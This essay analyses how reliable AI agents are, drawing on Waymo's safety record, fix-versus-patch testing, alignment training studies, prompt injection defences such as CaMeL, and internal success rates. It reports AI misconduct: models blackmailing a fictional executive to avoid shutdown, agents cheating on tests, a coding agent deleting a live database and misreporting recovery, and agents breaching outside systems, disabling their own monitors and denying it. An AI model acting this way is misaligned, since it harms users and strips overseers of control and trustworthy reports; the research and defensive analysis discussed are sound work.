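Real software has often been closer to the discouraging case. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system that had failed 40 times after 6,380 units of running time and 130 times after 74,364. Those figures give a b of about 0.48, so halving the failure rate would take nearly four times as much total running time. They explain that the faults that cause the most failures are found and fixed first, leaving many faults that each cause failures very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and there is evidence that some large systems eventually stopped improving because the next fix was as likely to do harm as good.

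If b is 0.5, each nine takes 100 times as many tasks as the last, and the "march of nines" may be harder for agents than Karpathy suggests. A company can offset some of the added time by running many more copies of an agent, since the curve depends on tasks, not years. Nobody can yet say what b is for agents in general use. Pan and colleagues found no public record that links agents' failures in the field to how much work the agents had done and which version was running. Without that information, incident reports can't be turned into a failure rate, however many accumulate.

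### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the fullest record of any AI system that works unsupervised where mistakes can kill. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

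Developers were more optimistic. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years, and Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but neither prediction came true. Estimates of how long the evidence would take to gather are also out of date, because they assumed small fleets. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was giving 50,000 rides a week when the safety researcher Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that, at that rate, it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to match the average driver. Waymo now has roughly 3,000 cars, and by June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

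Waymo publishes its number of crashes alongside the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. Some of the counts below are calculated from the percentages it gives.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
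| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Three serious crashes is a small sample, but even the highest plausible total at 95% confidence, about 7.75, would be 87% below the human figure. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, and in most of them the other driver probably hit the Waymo. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found Waymos rear-ended other cars 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

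The comparison depends on how the human crash rate is estimated. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Some of the human drivers are drunk or distracted, and many have older cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little, since a study with the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than the newest ones. But Waymo has no equivalent figures for sober, attentive drivers, and it can't adjust for the time of day.

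The IIHS study is the best outside check. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that researchers read 736 federal reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. Counting only such crashes, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could make this comparison only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to publish their driverless mileage.

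A decade after Kalra and Paddock's estimate, the evidence on injuries is strong but the evidence on deaths is still missing, much as their arithmetic implied. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles they calculated, but that figure assumes no deaths at all and uses an average death rate for every kind of American road. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman puts the necessary distance at a billion miles, which Waymo would reach around the end of 2029 at four million miles a week.

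### Better driving or easier roads?

Waymo's cars had 34 crashes that set off an airbag in their first 71.1 million miles and about 46 in the next 200 million, so the rate per mile roughly halved. On a growth curve where total crashes rise as miles to the power b, those totals give a b of about 0.64. The estimate is rough because the mix of cities changed and Waymo sometimes revises its methods.

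More recently, Waymo's improvement has levelled off. The company reported 83% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, and 82% fewer at both 220 million and 271 million. This may be because it was expanding into new places, or because better software can prevent only some of the remaining crashes if most are other drivers' fault. Such trends can be misleading. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. Waymo's improvement was too small to distinguish from none, but it already had the lowest rate of the four companies.

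Restricting where Waymo's cars drive can't explain most of the gap with human drivers, because the humans in the comparison drove in the same areas. Repairs and better software probably explain much of the fall in the airbag rate, since Waymo was adding cities at the time. But the restrictions do explain how Waymo could remove the driver. Its published comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas with hardly any snow. In new cities, Waymo carries employees without a driver before it carries the public, and in Dallas it opened its service on surface streets to everyone before it began driverless tests on freeways. Remote workers also answer queries from the software when it can't resolve a situation.

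Gradual fixes did produce an AI system at Waymo that can work without a driver, which supports the incrementalists. Skeptics can answer that this took well over a decade of work on one task, on roads the company chose, with people still on call. Both readings are fair. Waymo's claim to trustworthy autonomy, which is limited to avoiding injuries on those streets, is stronger than that of any general-purpose agent.

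### How far the comparison carries over

Agents' work is much more open-ended than driving. Every car trip uses the same few controls, and a left turn in Phoenix is a lot like one in Atlanta. An office agent might reconcile invoices in the morning and delete old accounts in the afternoon, and a clean record on invoices is little evidence that it will handle deletions safely. Agents also face attackers. Pedestrians rarely try to make a car crash, but someone who plants instructions on a web page is looking for the one input that works, and a failure rate measured on ordinary pages doesn't cover that. Federal rules also require companies to report driverless crashes, which is why outsiders could check Waymo's figures.

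In other respects agents are easier to test. A car has to cover real miles, but a developer can run 1,000 copies of an agent at once in a simulated airline. If each rebooking takes ten minutes, the copies can finish 600,000 in about four days. Butler and Finelli calculated that the test that would take 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second would take about 16 months for a system with one input a day, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They set this case aside because flight controls receive inputs far more often, but inputs are infrequent in a lot of office work.

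Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agreed that fast computers had made very long tests feasible, but doubted whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that judged the results could be trusted. Both doubts are serious for agents. Simulated passengers ask only for what their designers thought of, and a language model that judges 600,000 runs can easily miss one disaster. Simulation is more convincing when it starts from real cases. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. An airline could do the same with its worst past bookings, although this tests only for disasters that have already happened to people.

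Agents' biggest advantage is that people can often undo their actions. A company with a good backup can restore a deleted database, whereas nobody can reverse a collision. In the earlier example, a backup raised the acceptable rate of severe failures to one in 2,000, which takes only 6,000 tasks without a severe failure to show. A company could therefore let an agent work unchecked on reversible jobs within weeks, while a person still approves every irreversible action and records what the agent would have done. Those records count towards the 600,000 tasks, and the company can collect them without any customer losing a ticket.

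## Telling a lasting fix from a patch

How quickly repairs make an agent safe depends on how many faults each repair removes. Suppose an agent has 1,000 rare faults, each of which causes a severe failure once in ten million tasks. Together they cause one severe failure in 10,000 tasks, and the developers have to remove 950 of them to reduce that to one in 200,000. If they remove each fault only after it has done damage, they will need 950 severe failures and about 30 million tasks to get there. If each repair also removes 19 related faults that haven't caused trouble yet, they will need 48 failures and about 1.5 million tasks. For an airline with 10,000 rebookings a day, the first approach would take about eight years and the second about five months.

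A patch stops only the failure that prompted it, while a lasting fix also removes related failures that nobody tested for. The incremental view holds only if many fixes are lasting. The two kinds look the same on the day of release because both stop the known failure.

### A test for fixes

Suppose a passenger asks on a Wednesday to move their flight to "next Friday". The agent offers a flight that leaves in two days, and the passenger accepts without reading the date, but they meant the Friday after that. The developer adds a rule that "next Friday" means the Friday of the following week. The agent now gets this request right.

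To find out whether the new line is more than a patch, the developer needs a written description of the kind of failure it should prevent. "Misreads 'next Friday'" is too narrow, and "gets bookings wrong" is too broad. "Books a date the passenger didn't mean" is about right. A colleague then collects other ways this can happen, such as a date that doesn't match the weekday the passenger gives, or a flight that leaves just after midnight, and hides them from the developer until the fix is finished. The new line doesn't help with the midnight flight. A program that tells the passenger "this flight leaves in two days, late on Thursday night" before asking them to confirm would probably help in all these cases.

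The failure has to be described before the fix is judged, because the description can determine whether the fix counts as lasting. Anthropic's engineers changed a tool to accept only full file paths. This was a lasting fix for mistakes with relative paths, but not for an agent that opens the wrong file by its full path.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measure a fix by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closes:

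share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a fix cuts an agent's failure rate from 40% to 4% on the known cases but only from 40% to 30% on the hidden ones, it is mostly a patch, because it removed 90% of the failures on the known cases and only 25% on the hidden ones. The hidden set also has to be large enough to distinguish a real improvement from luck. With 100 hidden cases, a fall from 40 failures to 30 could easily be luck, while with 400 cases a fall from 160 to 120 probably isn't.

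A fix can also pass by making the agent useless, since an agent that refuses every request never books the wrong date. Chen and colleagues therefore reject any fix that makes a model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

The last step is to repeat the tests after the next model update. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues, 2026) recommends this because newer models aren't always more reliable. It also suggests that calibration and safety improved more than consistency and discrimination because developers trained models for calibration and safety. If so, work on some kinds of reliability has done little for the others.

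Newer models are also better at noticing when they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the reverse. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so a fixed test can be useful for comparing models even if its failure rate doesn't match the rate in real use. OpenAI also monitors real work and runs audits in which other agents search for misbehaviour, and it turns what the audits find into new fixed tests.

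### Teaching a model why

Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. It is a good test of the incremental view, because developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet.

In 2025 Anthropic published a test that puts AI models into fictional dilemmas. In one of them, an agent reads a company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut the agent down and is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes blackmailed the executive. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop this behavior.

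The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. The training worked much better when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning. They then tried a quite different set of examples, in which a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
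|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples did as well as the largest set of dilemmas while using about 1/28 as much text. They did so even though they contain only conversation and the test requires an agent to act on its own with tools.

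Judging by this test alone, a developer might choose either. But Anthropic also has a broader automated audit, which looks for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The same difference appeared in models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on imitation dilemmas and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. (The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker than the experiments.)

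The patch did more harm than good because it removed the misbehaviour from the one place where the company was looking for it and left most of it in place elsewhere, so the test no longer worked as a warning. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky for that reason, though they think it sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular trick that gets a model to break its rules.

They traced the original failure to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tool use, and in an unfamiliar setting the model seemed to fall back on how AIs behave in the fiction it was trained on. In another experiment, training on stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a small model, the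 benefit of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This is the best evidence so far that a lasting fix to a model's behaviour is possible, and it supports the incrementalists. But it comes from the company that makes the model and covers a few kinds of severe misbehaviour in invented scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the dilemmas doesn't rule out harmful actions that their tests miss.

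The result also depended on a step that few people would have expected to matter. After drafting the advice examples, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant principles and rewrote its answer to fit them better. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1%. A description such as "ethical advice to people" is therefore not enough to tell whether a set of examples will fix the problem or barely work.

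### How often training carries over

Other attempts have gone less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on a model trained partway through its development on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs influenced the model in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear once the model learned to reason. The choice of documents made little difference on realistic tests of chat and agents. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because OpenAI used different documents and a different model, but they show that a method that works for one company may not work for another.

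The effect of alignment training also depends on what the model was trained on before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after first training them on different documents about how they should behave, and the models generalized to different values. A company that reuses last year's successful training on this year's model may therefore get a different result.

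Removing bad examples doesn't reliably remove the behaviour either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits of Google's Gemini, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in the same fictional test. Both came largely from an earlier "teacher" model that had written Gemini's training examples. Having a different model write the answers to a small set of prompts got rid of both traits, but leaving those prompts out altogether didn't. Engels and Nanda don't yet know which features of the remaining examples pass the behaviour on. A developer who deletes every example of a wrong date could therefore reasonably but wrongly believe the problem is solved.

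*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the research on ethical advice that Kutasov and colleagues published seven months earlier, also from Anthropic, which showed only that training can carry over. A forecast of how fast agents will improve should probably give more weight to Lindsey's assessment, because such a forecast depends on the typical fix rather than the best one.

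Finding the cause of a failure may also be getting harder. Developers often start from a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team is working on ways to read a model's internal activity instead.

The most encouraging evidence on how often fixes carry over is from August 2026, when Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for fixes. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures in small models, including deception, made-up claims and obedience to planted instructions. They proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and used the score to choose the next method. For each failure, the score combined three to five public tests so that closing 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero. The agents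 never saw the test questions and didn't know another test existed.

On that hidden test, the top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and almost always held in conversations where another AI tried to provoke the failure. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement didn't carry over. This fits what Kutasov and colleagues found and suggests an easy precaution, which is to judge every fix by several tests that approach the same failure differently.

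Ten out of ten is a strong result for the incrementalists, but a method can beat an untrained model on a hidden test and still leave most of the failures in place. The researchers also chose failures that already have good public tests, and the severe failures that worry companies most may not have any. The agents also needed watching. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, such as making training examples that imitated the test or resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Human developers under pressure to show progress could do either without quite meaning to, so someone else should hold the hidden test cases.

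### Why planted instructions are hard to stop

Wrong dates don't change to get round a fix. Prompt injection is harder, because after every fix somebody may look for whatever it missed.

The model receives the rebooking agent's whole prompt as a single sequence of tokens, whoever wrote each part, with no separate channel for commands. Developers can label the parts and train the model to obey some and only read others, but the labels are also tokens, and the training produces a strong habit without guaranteeing that the model will always follow it. A conventional database can provide that guarantee. A program can send it a command and a customer's name separately, and the database will never run the name as a command, whatever the customer typed.

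Separating information from instructions by meaning doesn't work cleanly either, because useful information often tells the agent what to do. A notice that says "this flight is cancelled, passengers must rebook by 6 p.m." should change what the agent does next, but a planted notice could look much the same. The agent has to judge whether to believe it, and people get that judgment wrong too, as email fraud shows.

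In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way that the equivalent attack on databases is. It advised developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage.

An attacker can also keep trying. Suppose a planted instruction works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. The attacker then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. A fix that cuts the rate from 10% to 1% means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts on average, which may well put off a casual attacker but won't stop one who can automate the attempts. An attack that works on one copy of an agent may also work on every other copy, in which case voting between them won't help.

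### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

Developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack until something succeeds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, which are attempts by the user to make a model break its rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

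The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and none withstood the attacks. Against two prompt injection defences, known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive ones more than 95%. The researchers also held a competition in which over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one of these two defences and 178 on the other.

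These defences were patches by the test for a lasting fix. Three of them had even trained a model on example attacks in the hope that it would learn to resist new ones. This is close to ideal evidence for a skeptic, because fix after fix stopped little beyond the cases its makers had thought of.

The numbers don't show how often a real attack would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, access to the model's internals, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. They also tested each defence alone, so a company that uses several might do better, unless one attack gets past them all. The results are from October 2025, so they aren't direct evidence about the models people use now.

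Attacks from a fixed list can succeed 1% of the time against a defence that fails 95% of the time against someone who has studied it. The same caution applies to the training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found for prompt injection. A hidden test is a good check on a fix for wrong dates, but its cases were still written before anyone saw the fix. For prompt injection, the unseen attacks have to come from people who know exactly what the developer did, have time to work on it, and preferably get paid when they succeed.

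### Limiting what planted text can do

Developers can instead accept that planted text will sometimes mislead the model, and limit the harm that results. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025. Several of them also worked on the adaptive tests.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. Suppose a passenger writes, "Move me to the flight in my sister's email." The first model receives only this request. It writes a short program that finds the email, gets the flight number from it, looks up the flight, asks the passenger to confirm and changes the booking. The second model reads the email and returns the flight number, but it has no tools and can't add steps to the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks a set of rules before every action. One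 rule might be that a customer's details may go only to that customer.

If someone has planted "send this passenger's passport number to the following address" in the email, the second model may well follow the instruction, but nothing happens because the program has no step that sends passport numbers anywhere. This protection comes from the structure of the system and doesn't depend on how the attacker words the instruction. The 12 defences lacked this property. As with a formal proof, the guarantee is only as good as the rules and the software that enforces them.

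On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. If a person has to do the additional seven tasks in every hundred at $50 each, the protection costs about $3.50 a task. By the formula for when to check an agent's work, it is worth that cost if it prevents a million-dollar theft more often than once in about 290,000 tasks.

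Attackers can still plant text that makes the second model return the wrong flight number, and then only the passenger's confirmation can catch the error. Such text can also make a summary false without breaking any rule about where information may go. Somebody also has to write the rules for every tool. If the rules are too strict, the system will ask for approval so often that people click "yes" without reading, as they did with Claude Code.

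Both incrementalists and skeptics can cite CaMeL as evidence. It removes a whole class of failures at once by adding software around ordinary language models, which is how incrementalists expect progress to happen. But it doesn't make the model any better at recognising a planted instruction, and skeptics such as Marcus have long argued that reliable systems would need explicit rules to do what the model can't. For an airline, the useful question is whether a program can set out the job before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote.

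A model can usually plan how to rebook a flight without reading untrusted text. It can't plan much for "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" that way, because the emails determine what has to happen next. If the planning model reads them, it is no longer protected from malicious instructions they may contain. An assistant with that job needs either a person to approve each consequential action or permissions so narrow that a successful attack can't do much harm.

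## Comparing test scores with the record of agents in use

Until recently, nearly everything outsiders knew about how well agents perform came from tests. In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on the work its researchers give to agents, and Google published similar figures in October. These researchers are expert users with access to the newest models, so few companies should expect better results on similar work. AI companies have also disclosed cases in which their agents did damage or broke through the limits set for them.

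### Nearly half of the medium-sized tasks

For its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions as successes or failures, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. It counted only tasks whose real outcome the classifier could establish, which could greatly affect the success rate. For example, if the classifier could settle 600 of 1,000 sessions and found that 46% of those succeeded, the success rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the other 400.

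OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of these people may only have answered a question, but an agent that needs someone to get it back on track can't be left to work alone.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

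| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method after September, so these rates can't be combined with the earlier ones. But within the November figures, success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones in seven months.

The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

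| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

When tasks are grouped into broader categories, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

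This order is surprising if agents are supposed to do best where a program can check the result, because server code is much easier to check than a progress report. One likely explanation is that a server crash is an obvious failure, while a report with a mistake in it may be counted as a success if nobody notices. The figures are therefore a poor guide to whether agents are better at writing than at programming. They are more useful for deciding what to delegate, since agents can usually monitor a training run but usually fail to launch one.

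None of these rates would be acceptable for important work that nobody checks, yet OpenAI's researchers are using agents more. Between May and October, the average daily agent work per researcher rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports.

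Even at these rates, agents can save time if somebody reviews their work. If an agent has a 35% chance of success on a six-hour task, and a researcher spends an hour checking the result and redoes the task when the agent fails, the researcher spends an average of 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours. If the check takes two and a half hours, the average rises to 6.4 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Some checks probably take that long, since TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

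Agents can speed up a whole company even if they are unreliable. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the increase to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses that estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration in the company's own research, though agents were automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

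### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

The writer Ramez Naam thinks these internal figures show that the best-known graphs of AI progress are badly misleading. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's time horizons and newer models' general capability scores are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

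Google published figures for only one period, so they show no trend. For OpenAI, Naam finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), METR's logistic curve can be drawn through the two success rates for each month:

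| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes | 25% |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 12% |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's latest estimate of four, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Skeptics would expect this result, which is less favorable to the incremental view than METR's own figures, where the 80% horizon may have caught up again in 2026.

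The calculation is fragile, however, because it estimates success on 15-minute tasks from results on tasks of two hours or more. If the October rates had been 48% and 34% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes, more than double its March value. The classifier could easily produce changes that small.

The internal figures may also understate what agents can do, for several reasons. First, people hand over harder work as models improve. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, and its users give it equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 40%. Its successor succeeds at 70% of routine tasks and 30% of difficult ones, so people give it three difficult tasks for every routine one. The overall rate is still 40%, although the new agent is better at both kinds.

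The mix of tasks can also change in the agent's favour. If people learn which jobs the old agent does well and give it three routine tasks for every difficult one, its success rate rises from 40% to 50% even though the agent hasn't improved. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may have come from changes in what researchers delegate. In September the company had seen researchers delegate more high-level and longer work. Nobody can tell from the published rates which effect is larger, but a company could find out by giving every new model the same few hundred old tasks.

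Some requests are also unclear or impossible. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and for faults in the tools agents use, and says the uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions much. The adjustment is fair for impossible tasks, since no agent could do them. It is more debatable for unclear ones, because a good employee would ask what a vague request means, and an agent that guesses wrong has failed at part of the job.

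The estimates of human time are probably the largest cause of the gap. METR times people who are new to the task, and in its experiment with its own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume someone who knows the system, dividing Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 by those numbers leaves a gap of roughly two to eight times. METR has also found that agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

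Naam also compares a projection with a measurement. The longest 80% horizon METR has measured is about four hours, still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. For a company whose staff know their work well, the internal figures are a better guide than the benchmark. But they don't show that the improvement METR measured isn't real, because success on OpenAI's longer tasks also rose quickly.

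### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoided the problem of a changing mix of tasks by choosing the tasks itself. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a set of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather the background and use tools as an employee would, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

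The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. That doesn't mean they completed 65% of the tasks, since an article that meets two-thirds of the requirements still needs somebody to write or repair the rest. AI failed every task that Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, gave it in an earlier attempt, but he didn't expect that to last until the end of the decade.

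Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee.

Eleven tasks at one organisation is a small sample, and a new employee might also need several drafts. But as skeptics would predict, progress has been slower on work like research plans than on games, where every win and loss is recorded automatically. In the six months before October, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of their games at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart.

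Agents also struggled to judge their own research in another 2026 test, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The testers gave agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the main research questions from two papers, as written down by each paper's authors. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They understood the questions and suggested approaches much like the authors' own, but they couldn't tell when they had solved a problem adequately. The authors rated the quality of one submission at two out of four and the other at one.

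Failures of this sort can become harder to notice as models improve. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests agents on office projects that involve thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. In June, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models missed relevant files or produced something unusable, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that depended on combining several sources. A reviewer can reject an unusable report quickly but may have to reread the sources to find a missing detail, so each report from a better agent can take longer to check even if the agent fails less often.

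### Incidents in use

Success rates leave out how much damage a failure does. For that, the public has to rely mostly on reports of individual incidents.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted a live database although he had told it to change nothing, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate live databases from those used for development, where the same mistake does far less harm.

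The incidents of 2026 involved much more capable agents. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

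A month later, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

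OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a system it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Some other research continued under tighter restrictions.

ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 October. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

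Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* notes that agents from Anthropic as well as OpenAI have used unexpectedly dangerous tactics to break into other companies' systems. October's press reports about Anthropic's agents helped prompt Marcus's call for a recall.

### Incompetence and overreach

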